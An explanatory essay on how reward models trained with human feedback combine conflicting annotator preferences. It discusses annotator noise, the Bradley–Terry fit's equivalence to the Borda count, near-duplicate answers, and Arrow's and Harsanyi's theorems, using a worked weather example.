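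Many disagreements are also milder than a simple count suggests. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which highly trained annotators and a second group judged the same 209 pairs of answers, on topics including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one answer and the other called a tie. Opposite verdicts might be more common on questions without a correct answer.

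Some newer datasets recruit a wider range of people to capture disagreement about values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and had them rate answers from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversial subjects. This gives a realistic picture of what each person wants to discuss. But two people rarely judged the same answers, so differences between their ratings reflect both their tastes and what they read.

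In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) identified another reason ordinary datasets can understate disagreement. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Developers usually use such models to generate the answers that annotators compare, so annotators often have to choose between two versions of the same view. In the valley, this would be like offering people a choice between 10 and 11 millimetres of rain, which wouldn't show who wants sun.

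To fix this, the researchers prompted a model to make the candidate answers differ from one another. They collected Community Alignment this way, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Many of its opening prompts went to ten or more people, so researchers can compare how different people judged the same answers.

Using language models as annotators would probably hide disagreement even more. Pan and colleagues had four leading models label comparisons from MultiPref. The researchers wanted 200 high-disagreement examples for a test but found only 115.

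### Asking annotators twice

Few of these datasets include repeat questions, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which people compared a chatbot's responses to a query and marked one as slightly or much better, or both as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases, as would be expected if each of them gave their usual judgment 80% of the time. Their judgments were about as unstable as answers to the least stable of Keswani and colleagues' questions about kidney patients.

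People were less consistent when their preference was weak. When asked again, they chose the same way in 17 of the 29 comparisons they had first marked "slightly better" (58.6%), and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). With so few comparisons, 58.6% isn't clearly different from a coin toss. The researchers responded by testing their models only on comparisons marked "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but excludes the cases where detecting that a person hardly cares matters most.

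*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered anyway. The paper suggests that annotators often do the same with unfamiliar or abstract questions, though probably less often when one answer is plainly better.

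If inconsistent answers were harmless noise, they would mostly cancel out. To test this, the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of people would change some close votes, but a 13-point shift suggests that the inconsistent annotators also leaned in one direction.

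People who answer inconsistently may also have different values from everyone else, perhaps because they see more sides of a question. Removing them would then exclude a real point of view, so inconsistency isn't always a good reason to remove someone. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers with no preference behind them but keeping those from people who are weighing real considerations. They treat variation in the answers they keep as partly informative, since someone who picks an option 75% of the time has a weak preference for it.

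*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what people want household robots and similar machines to do, reduces noise by giving more weight to consistent participants, without removing anyone. Participants see a scene and select every action that would be appropriate. Everyone judges the same 20 scenes twice, and the researchers estimate each person's consistency from the share of actions on which the two rounds of answers match. However, this weighting gives a person who is torn over a hard question less influence than someone who answers it without much thought.

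### Why differing values are hard to model

Most datasets contain too few answers from each person to show what each person wants. PRISM has about five conversations per participant. The 821 usable judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from 87 people, or about nine each. Asking everyone the same question twice can show how inconsistent a population is, but it doesn't identify which people are inconsistent. Someone who picks one of two options 65% of the time will give two matching answers more often than not. A developer would have to ask the question seven times to have a 95% chance of seeing that person contradict themselves.

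Some methods need even more answers. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) start with a given list of values and try to learn how well different behaviours fit each value and how much weight people give it. For every pair of behaviours, their method needs a person's overall preference and a separate judgement for each value, so five values require six answers per pair.

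The result also depends on who the annotators are. Suppose a developer recruits people in the valley's hotels and finds holidaymakers and skiers in the right proportions, but no farmers. Only the skiers, 25 of every 60 people, prefer rain to sun, so the share choosing rain falls from 65% to 42% and most people now choose sun. Everyone would pass the repeat-question test, and recruiting more hotel guests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

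A model can serve a group poorly even when its training data includes that group, because a large group can dominate the average. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a small language model directly on comparisons from PRISM and Community Alignment and measured how strongly it favoured the answers that people in each education group chose. Groups with few annotators tended to have the worst results but hardly affected the overall score. The test used only 425 comparisons per dataset, so the figures for the smallest groups must be rough, but the same pattern appeared in both datasets.

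Developers could try using demographic information when they have few answers from each person, but they can usually learn little about an individual from it. Suppose 75% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group choose rain. This gap of 20 percentage points would be striking in a survey, but it accounts for a variance of only 0.01 in people's chances of choosing rain, compared with 0.2275 if each person always gave the same answer. If people differed only by group, two answers from the same person would match 56.5% of the time, only two points more often than if everyone had the same 65% chance of choosing rain.

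Age also barely helps predict which households want warmer winters. Older households value a warmer winter twice as much on average as younger ones do, but guessing that every household wants one would be right about 69% of the time for the older group and 64% for the younger. In the Moral Machine data, six personal characteristics, including age, gender, income and religious belief, each had only a small effect on people's choices. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that adding annotators' demographic details to a model didn't significantly improve its predictions of which comments they would call toxic.

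The alternative is to group people by their answers. In the valley this would work well, because everyone who prefers sun to rain also prefers sun to snow, and a few different questions would reveal all three groups. Real populations may not have such clear groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a trade-off in which adding groups makes each person's group fit them better but makes the groups harder to tell apart. They tested their method on artificial societies, so we don't yet know how clearly real people divide.

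Even a firm and predictable disagreement may not be about values. Two people who care equally about saving lives will choose different policies if they disagree about which danger is greater. In November 2001, Lerner and her colleagues asked 973 Americans how likely various harms were over the next 12 months. Estimates of the risk from terrorism depended on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but only among men, adults, white people and Republicans. If the survey had asked only which policies people preferred, differences in these estimates could easily have looked like differences in values.

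To separate the two, researchers have to ask about beliefs as well as choices, as Viscusi did. A survey described by Newswise, a service that distributes research announcements, asked about both for mass shootings and international terrorism. On average, people gave more weight to preventing deaths from mass shootings, even if they thought terrorism was the greater risk. Their beliefs about the danger can't explain the extra weight, so it must come from something else they care about or from how they understood the question.

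People can also use the same word for different values. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the repeat-question test can't detect this, and recommend asking annotators how they interpret the criteria. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. They give medicine as an example, where shared professional standards make the assumption plausible. It is much less plausible for annotators from five countries judging whether a chatbot's answer is respectful. A clearer question might settle their disagreement if they mean different things by "respectful", but not if they want different things from a chatbot.

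## What does a reward fitted to many people's answers represent?

Suppose a developer asks everyone in the valley to compare every pair of outcomes, stores the answers without names, and fits one reward to them. The farmers, holidaymakers and skiers all have consistent rankings and always answer according to them. The fitted reward can't match all three groups' rankings, and in general it doesn't match the average of their utilities either. Under simple conditions, it orders the outcomes by Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer an outcome to each of the others.

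### The formula and its assumptions

If *r*(*a*) is the score of outcome *a*, the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance of someone preferring *a* to *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The chance is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if *a* leads by 1, and 95% if *a* leads by 3.

To find the scores, the developer minimises a loss, which measures how badly the scores predict people's answers. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, the loss is

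$$L=-\sum_{a\neq b}p(a,b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

An answer adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance, and 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% chance.

The formula assumes that one set of scores governs everyone's answers, so a farmer and a holidaymaker are equally likely to choose rain over sun. It treats differences between answers as independent random noise. It also assumes that the probability of choosing one outcome over another depends only on the gap between their scores, whatever else is on the list, and that no choice is ever certain, because σ never reaches 0 or 1. But each person in the valley always gives the same answer, which depends on their group.

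### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The link to the Borda score holds only if every outcome has its own score, which the developer can change without affecting the others, and the data contains each pair of outcomes equally often.

Consider how the loss changes as the developer raises the score of one outcome, *a*. If *d* is its lead over another outcome *b*, and *p* is the share of people who prefer *a*, this pair adds

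$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

to the loss. The slope of this expression is σ(*d*) − *p*, which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Adding up the slopes for all the pairs that include *a* gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)}=\sum_{b\neq a}\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-p(a,b)\Big].$$

The slope must be zero at the minimum, so

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

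The predictions for individual pairs may be wrong, but for each outcome the predicted shares have the same total as the actual shares.

It remains to show that a higher total means a higher score. Let

$$f(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma\big(t-r(c)\big),$$

where *c* runs over the whole list. For any outcome *a*, *f*(*r*(*a*)) equals the total of its actual shares plus ½, because comparing *a* with itself adds σ(0). Every term in *f* rises as *t* rises, so a larger total always goes with a higher score. Dividing the totals by the number of other outcomes turns them into Borda scores and leaves the order unchanged.

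The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the 18th century. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics of the fit back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to training with human feedback and showed that the fit combines answers by Borda count whatever the hidden context is.

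### The valley's reward

Everyone ranks the flood last, so lowering its score always improves the predictions, and the loss has no minimum. Developers can solve this by adding a penalty for large scores, (λ/2)∑*r*(*a*)², where λ sets its strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores still rank the outcomes in order of Borda score.

But the penalty then determines how low the flood scores. If λ is 0.1, the flood scores about 2.7 below the average of the other three outcomes. If λ is 0.001, it scores about 6.4 below. People's answers are the same in both cases, but a machine that weighs a small risk of flood against better weather could choose differently depending on which λ was used.

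If we leave out the flood, the fitted rewards for the other three outcomes are finite without a penalty. 35% of people prefer sun to rain and 75% prefer it to snow, so sun's total is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10. Rain's total is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, and snow's is 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85. With the average reward set at zero, the fitted rewards are about 0.13 for sun, 0.07 for rain and −0.20 for snow. Sun gets the highest reward, although 65% of people prefer rain to sun.

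| Preference | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rain over sun | 65% | 48% |
| Sun over snow | 75% | 58% |
| Snow over rain | 60% | 43% |

The model predicts that 52% prefer sun to rain, when only 35% do. Each prediction in the table is about 17 percentage points too low. The three majorities form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce, so the fit removes the cyclic part, as it did for the inconsistent farmer. This time every person is consistent, and the cycle comes from combining their answers.

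Training can make the machine almost certain to choose sun over rain, even if sun's reward is only 0.067 higher. Suppose the machine starts out equally likely to choose either, and the penalty for straying from its starting behaviour has a strength β of 0.01. After training, the odds of it choosing sun over rain are *e* to the power of 0.067/0.01, or more than 800 to 1.

The fitted reward also depends on how the developer prepares the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair before fitting. Fitting a reward to those majority answers amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks outcomes by how many of the others they beat by majority. In the valley, rain, sun and snow each beat one of the other two, so all three would get the same reward.

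### What more data can and can't correct

Pukdee and colleagues show what the fit recovers when no set of scores matches the real shares. They prove that minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the average of

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

where *p* is the actual share for a pair and *q* is the predicted share. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. The fit is therefore the closest approximation that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

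They tested this on artificial data about 16 items. Some of the data came from a Bradley–Terry model, and the rest came from an altered version that no scores could match, though its best-fitting scores were the same. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the ordinary data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered data. The fitted scores came closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases, so the larger error that remained for the altered data came from the model and not from a shortage of answers.

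The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If the developer asks about rain and sun twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted reward for rain ends up about 0.2 above the reward for sun. The developer has changed the winner by changing how often each question appears, even though everyone's ranking is the same as before.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the preferred answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. Editing a bad answer to make a better one breaks this independence.

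### Near-duplicates

Suppose the developer adds a second version of sun, with one small cloud in the sky, to the list. People rank both versions the same relative to rain and snow, and split evenly on which of the two is better. Rain now has the highest total, 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.70, because its 0.65 against sun counts twice. Each version of sun gets 0.35 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.60, and snow gets 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.10.

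A different set of duplicates can make snow win. If the list has one version of sun, one of snow and four of rain, and people again split evenly among the versions of rain, snow's total is 2.65, compared with 2.55 for each version of rain and 2.15 for sun. A developer could therefore make any of the three win by choosing how many versions of each to include.

Near-duplicate answers can enter the data without anyone adding them deliberately. A language model asked for several answers to the same question often produces one answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions reflects how the developer sampled and filtered them as much as what people want. Deleting exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to spot.

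In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit can change substantially when a developer adds an answer almost identical to an existing one. They demonstrated this using the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance received the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates.

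Their solution is to give less weight to answers that resemble others. They treat all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. When fitting the reward, they multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both answers, and the penalty for an answer's large score by that answer's weight.

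In one of their illustrations, three answers sit at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer reduces that answer's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

In the valley, suppose sun, rain and snow each represent a third of all possible weather. The two versions of sun share one of these thirds, so each counts half as much as rain or snow. If comparing an outcome with itself counts as a tie, the totals are 1.60 for each version of sun, 1.55 for rain and 1.35 for snow. Each total is 0.5 higher than before the duplicate was added, so sun wins again.

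Procaccia and colleagues prove that small differences between near-copies change the weighted reward only slightly if people value similar answers similarly. In the Paris experiment, the weighted rewards stayed roughly the same after the researchers added the duplicates. But they used simulated annotators, and they say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Their proof also assumes that every pair of answers is compared many times, while in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison.

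Someone has to choose the measure of similarity that the method uses. Drizzle shares a weight with rain if it counts as a version of rain, but if it counts as a separate kind of weather, it gets a full weight of its own and can change the winner. This is the same problem as deciding when "rain" and "rain on dry soil" are different outcomes.

### When the fit matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which a reward fitted to many people's answers at least ranks outcomes by how good they are for people on average. A person's utility for an outcome can be written as the population's average plus that person's deviation from it. The ranking is correct if the deviations are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every outcome, and if that distribution meets a technical requirement, which common ones such as the bell curve do.

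Random misjudgements might satisfy this condition, but differences between groups usually don't. In the valley, someone who values snow much more than average is probably a skier, and so probably values sun less than average. The deviations are linked, so the theorem doesn't apply.

In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to American colleges and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority but much worse for the students who need the money, so showing the grant information has the higher average utility even though it is less popular, as in the example of the dry-soil farmer.

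The fitted reward can put the wrong option first even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population in which 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and everyone values option C at 2. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. The fit still puts B first, because the shares of people who prefer B to A and to C add up to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, while the shares who prefer A to B and to C add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

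B wins because the Borda score depends only on where each person ranks an outcome among the alternatives, so A's lead of 7 over B for most people counts the same as a lead of 0.1 would. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ignoring extreme values can be harmful, as in the grant example, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Collecting more comparisons isn't always enough to tell whether a change benefits people on average. Imagine two populations. In the first, half the people gain 3 from a change and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In the second, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split evenly when asked about the change, so any method that uses only those answers must treat them the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for two people whose answers each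 follow a Bradley–Terry model. Even with unlimited data, any method's estimate of their average rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version estimates an average and a spread for each answer, using the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues later fitted to language models' choices. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how much people value that answer, and the range should stay wide even with unlimited data.

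The researchers first tried this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. For each option from 0.8 upwards, half the population valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value was still its own number. An ordinary fit closely followed the Borda score instead of the average value. The new method gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8, where people's values differed.

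They then tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic. In one part, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest of two answers, and in the other, the less harmful one. Mixing the parts without recording which instructions applied creates hidden context. At first, though, the reward models could infer the instructions from the prompts, because most of the harmlessness prompts tried to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite instructions. When GPT-3.5 used the original instructions instead, it agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time.

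To measure the effect of hidden context, they compared how much the estimated averages vary between answers with how much each answer's own value varies:

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the averages}}{\text{variance of the averages}+\text{average variance within an answer}}.$$

If there is no hidden context, *r*² should be 1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on each part of the data and on the mixture.

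| Training data | *r*², average and spread | *r*², ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since *r*² was lowest when the two sets of instructions were combined. But no fixed value of *r*² indicates a problem, because the ten-value version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, the same as the other version gave for the mixture. The relabelling also made the conflict stronger than in the original dataset.

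A low *r*² doesn't show where the variation comes from. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's random errors as hidden context, so both wavering and firm disagreement can widen the range. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask the same people the same questions twice.

The researchers also tested whether the method could make a reward model safer. They used requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, so that being helpful conflicted with being harmless. Ordinary reward models trained on the mixture sometimes scored the unsafe answer above the safe one. This happened less often when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores, and the models remained about as good at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests.

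### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

If every outcome has its own score, the fitted reward scores *a* above *b* whenever everyone prefers *a* to *b*. Anyone who prefers *b* to some third outcome also prefers *a* to it, so *a* must win more comparisons in total. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. Changing the weight of a feature changes the score of every answer that has it.

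Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting one reward function to many people's answers can reverse a preference that everyone shares. We can turn their construction into a choice among six days of weather in another town, with a reward that must be a weighted sum of warmth and brightness.

| Day | Warmth | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
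| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Suppose that 60% of people like warmth but care three times as much about brightness, while the other 40% care only about cold weather. Everyone prefers C′ to C because C′ is brighter and colder. The majority values the extra brightness more than the lost warmth, and the minority likes the extra cold.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all 15 pairs gives a weight of about 0.22 to warmth and 0.09 to brightness. With these weights, C scores 0 and C′ scores −0.1 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.09, or about −0.018. C therefore gets a higher reward than C′, although nobody ranks C above C′.

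This happens because of the other 14 pairs, in each of which 60% of people prefer the warmer day. Since A beats B by the same margin as B beats C, the best fit makes the gaps between their scores similar. But B is brighter than C and no brighter than A, so similar gaps leave little weight for brightness. Putting C′ above C would require giving brightness more than twice the weight of warmth, which would make the predictions for the other pairs worse. C and C′ are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds little error.

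Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a broad family of loss functions, not just the Bradley–Terry one, even if the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. Fitting to majority verdicts doesn't prevent it. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

Ge and colleagues also show that the problem is avoidable. In their example, a reward that weighted brightness three times as heavily as warmth would respect the unanimous preference. They propose a rule that is limited to rankings the features can produce, preserves every unanimous preference, and then places outcomes with many majority wins as high as possible. They emphasise that their results are theoretical. They prove that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Developers also often train a model's features along with its weights, which gives the fit more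 freedom than in the example.

### The case for the Borda score

There is a reasonable argument for choosing sun even when 65% of people prefer rain. Only the 25% of people who ski rank sun last, while the 35% who are on holiday rank rain last and the 40% who farm rank snow last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda score favours outcomes that many people find acceptable over those with narrower but stronger support. For a machine that sets everyone's weather, finding a widely acceptable outcome may be a better aim than satisfying the largest group.

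Critics reply that broad acceptability can favour bland answers. A poem that some readers love and others hate may lose to one that nobody minds. That result could be right for a public notice but poor for a chatbot that can write something different for each reader.

The Borda score also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose a quarter of the farmers, or 10% of the population, claim to prefer snow to sun. Sun's total falls to 1.00, snow's rises to 0.95, and rain, the farmers' favourite, wins with 1.05. But if all the farmers make this claim, snow wins with 1.25, and they get their least favourite.

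Some alternatives to the Borda score need information that the data don't contain. For example, the share of people who prefer each outcome in each pair doesn't determine how many people rank each outcome first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for an outcome's place in each person's ranking, Borda's is essentially the only one that works with those shares alone. Rules that count majority wins also work with those shares alone, so a developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model is choosing the Borda score over other usable rules, often without realising it.

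## Can any rule combine conflicting rankings fairly?

Suppose the people of the valley choose the weather by majority vote. Rain beats sun by 65% to 35%, because farmers and skiers prefer it. Sun beats snow by 75% to 25%, because farmers and holidaymakers prefer it. But snow beats rain by 60% to 40%, because holidaymakers and skiers prefer it. Whichever weather the machine produces, a majority would prefer one of the others.

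This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits its discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. As with the inconsistent farmer, no reward function can match all three majority preferences. The farmer could have dropped one preference, but each person in the valley already has a consistent ranking, so nobody has a mistake to correct.

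Voting in stages always produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If people vote first on rain and sun, and the winner then faces snow, snow wins. If they start with sun and snow, rain wins, and if they start with snow and rain, sun wins.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. A rule, in his sense, takes everyone's rankings and returns one combined ranking. In their modern form, his conditions for an acceptable rule are:

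1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings.
2. Social ordering: the combined ranking is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
3. Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the combined ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
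5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three outcomes and a finite number of people. Majority voting fails only the second, because it can rank outcomes in a cycle. A reward function always meets that condition, because it gives each outcome a number and numbers can't form a cycle. Any method of turning people's rankings into a reward function must therefore break at least one of the other four.

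*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows why no rule for combining rankings of three or more outcomes can meet all of Arrow's fairness conditions. The first proof takes a rule that meets every condition except non-dictatorship and shows that it must have a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.

Suppose everyone ranks snow either first or last, though they may disagree about which. The combined ranking must then put snow first or last too. Suppose it instead put rain at least as high as snow, and snow at least as high as sun. Everyone could then move sun above rain without changing how they rank either of them against snow. By independence, the combined ranking would keep both comparisons with snow, so it would put rain at least as high as sun. But everyone now prefers sun to rain, so this would violate unanimity.

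Next, suppose everyone ranks snow last, so the combined ranking does too. One by one, people move snow from last place to first. Once everyone has done so, the combined ranking must put snow first, so at some point one person, whom we'll call Ada, makes a move that takes it off the bottom. It then goes straight to the top, because everyone still ranks it either first or last.

Ada also decides between rain and sun. Suppose she ranks rain first, snow second and sun third. Everyone who moved before her ranks snow first, everyone after her ranks it last, and these other people can rank rain and sun however they like. Each person now ranks rain against snow as they did just before Ada's move, when the combined ranking had snow last, so rain comes above snow. Each person ranks snow against sun as they did just after her move, when the combined ranking had snow first, so snow comes above sun. The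 combined ranking therefore puts rain above sun, even if everyone except Ada prefers sun. By independence, the position of snow doesn't affect this result, so rain comes above sun whenever Ada prefers it. The same argument works if she prefers sun.

If we repeat the argument with sun in place of snow, we find somebody who decides between rain and snow. That person must be Ada, because her move reversed the combined ranking of rain and snow while everyone else's ranking stayed the same. She decides between sun and snow for the same reason, which makes her a dictator.

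### What each way out gives up

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if people's rankings can only take certain forms. Single-peaked rankings, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948, are one example. Rankings are single-peaked if the outcomes can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. If there are no ties, majority voting then gives a transitive ranking.

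For example, suppose the machine controls only the temperature. Skiers want −5°C, farmers 15°C and holidaymakers 25°C, and each group likes a temperature less the further it is from the group's favourite. Then 15°C beats any colder temperature with at least 75% of the vote, because farmers and holidaymakers prefer it, and any hotter one with at least 65%, because farmers and skiers prefer it.

Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle aren't single-peaked along any line. The valley's rankings have the same pattern. If three outcomes are in a line, nobody with a single-peaked ranking puts the middle one last. But farmers rank snow last of the three, holidaymakers rank rain last, and skiers rank sun last, so none of the three can go in the middle.

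Arrow accepted that a rule needn't handle rankings that will never arise. If selfish people are dividing a pie, the rule doesn't have to work for someone who wants a smaller slice. But knowing that people are selfish doesn't prevent cycles. Suppose three people can divide the pie 60-40-0, 0-60-40 or 40-0-60, in percentages. Two of them prefer the second division to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. A developer would need evidence that people's rankings take a form that prevents cycles. Rankings of chatbot answers seem unlikely to, because the answers can differ in tone, length, accuracy and caution all at once.

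Another possibility is to relax social ordering by allowing the combined ranking to treat A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but still put A above C. Allan Gibbard proved that this leaves only rules under which each member of some group has a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the combined ranking then puts A above B whenever every member of the group does, and never puts B above A if any member strictly prefers A. A reward function can't represent a ranking that relaxes social ordering in this way, because if A and B have equal scores, and so do B and C, then A and C must too.

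The Bradley–Terry fit violates independence because it ranks outcomes by Borda score. When a quarter of the farmers claimed to prefer snow to sun, rain overtook sun, even though nobody had changed their answer about rain and sun.

Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that the choice among the surviving candidates shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead one. The Borda score fails this test too. If the machine can no longer make snow and the developer removes snow from the list, rain beats sun. But the encyclopedia notes that Arrow's example doesn't quite fit his condition. When a candidate dies, the list changes and the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas independence compares different preferences over the same list.

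The economist Ian Little questioned the condition in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new combined ranking, but it need not resemble the old one in any particular respect. A defender of the Borda score could add that the other outcomes carry information. A skier who ranks snow first, rain second and sun third may care more about getting snow instead of sun than a holidaymaker who ranks the two next to each other. But this is weak evidence of how much someone cares, because a developer can put more outcomes between any two by adding them to the list.

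Measuring how strongly people prefer one outcome to another would be better than only ranking the outcomes. Arrow's framework leaves this information out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Standard gambles can measure strength of preference, but they put each person's utilities on a separate scale. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains if a rule uses cardinal utilities but cannot compare them between people. To avoid the impossibility, the rule needs interpersonal comparisons, such as the judgement that one person gains more from an outcome than another loses.

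### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities together. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that society's combined preferences meet them too, and that unanimity holds for lotteries as well as for outcomes. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility and *W* is society's, and a flood has utility 0 for everyone and for society, then

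$$W(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x),$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on person *i*. If there is some pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, as everyone in the valley does with rain and flood, then no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

The proof begins with two lotteries and assumes everyone is indifferent between them. Society must then be indifferent too. If society preferred the first, we could mix a tiny chance of flood into the first lottery and an equal chance of rain into the second. Everyone would then prefer the second, because everyone prefers rain to flood. But if the chance was small enough, society would still prefer the first by continuity, which would violate unanimity.

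So society's utility for a lottery depends only on each person's average utility under that lottery. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's utility is halfway between their utilities for the two, and society's utility is halfway between its utilities for the two. Other odds change the weights in these averages, but the weights are the same for society as for each person, so society's utility must be a linear function of people's utilities. Since society's utility is zero when everyone's is zero, it is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

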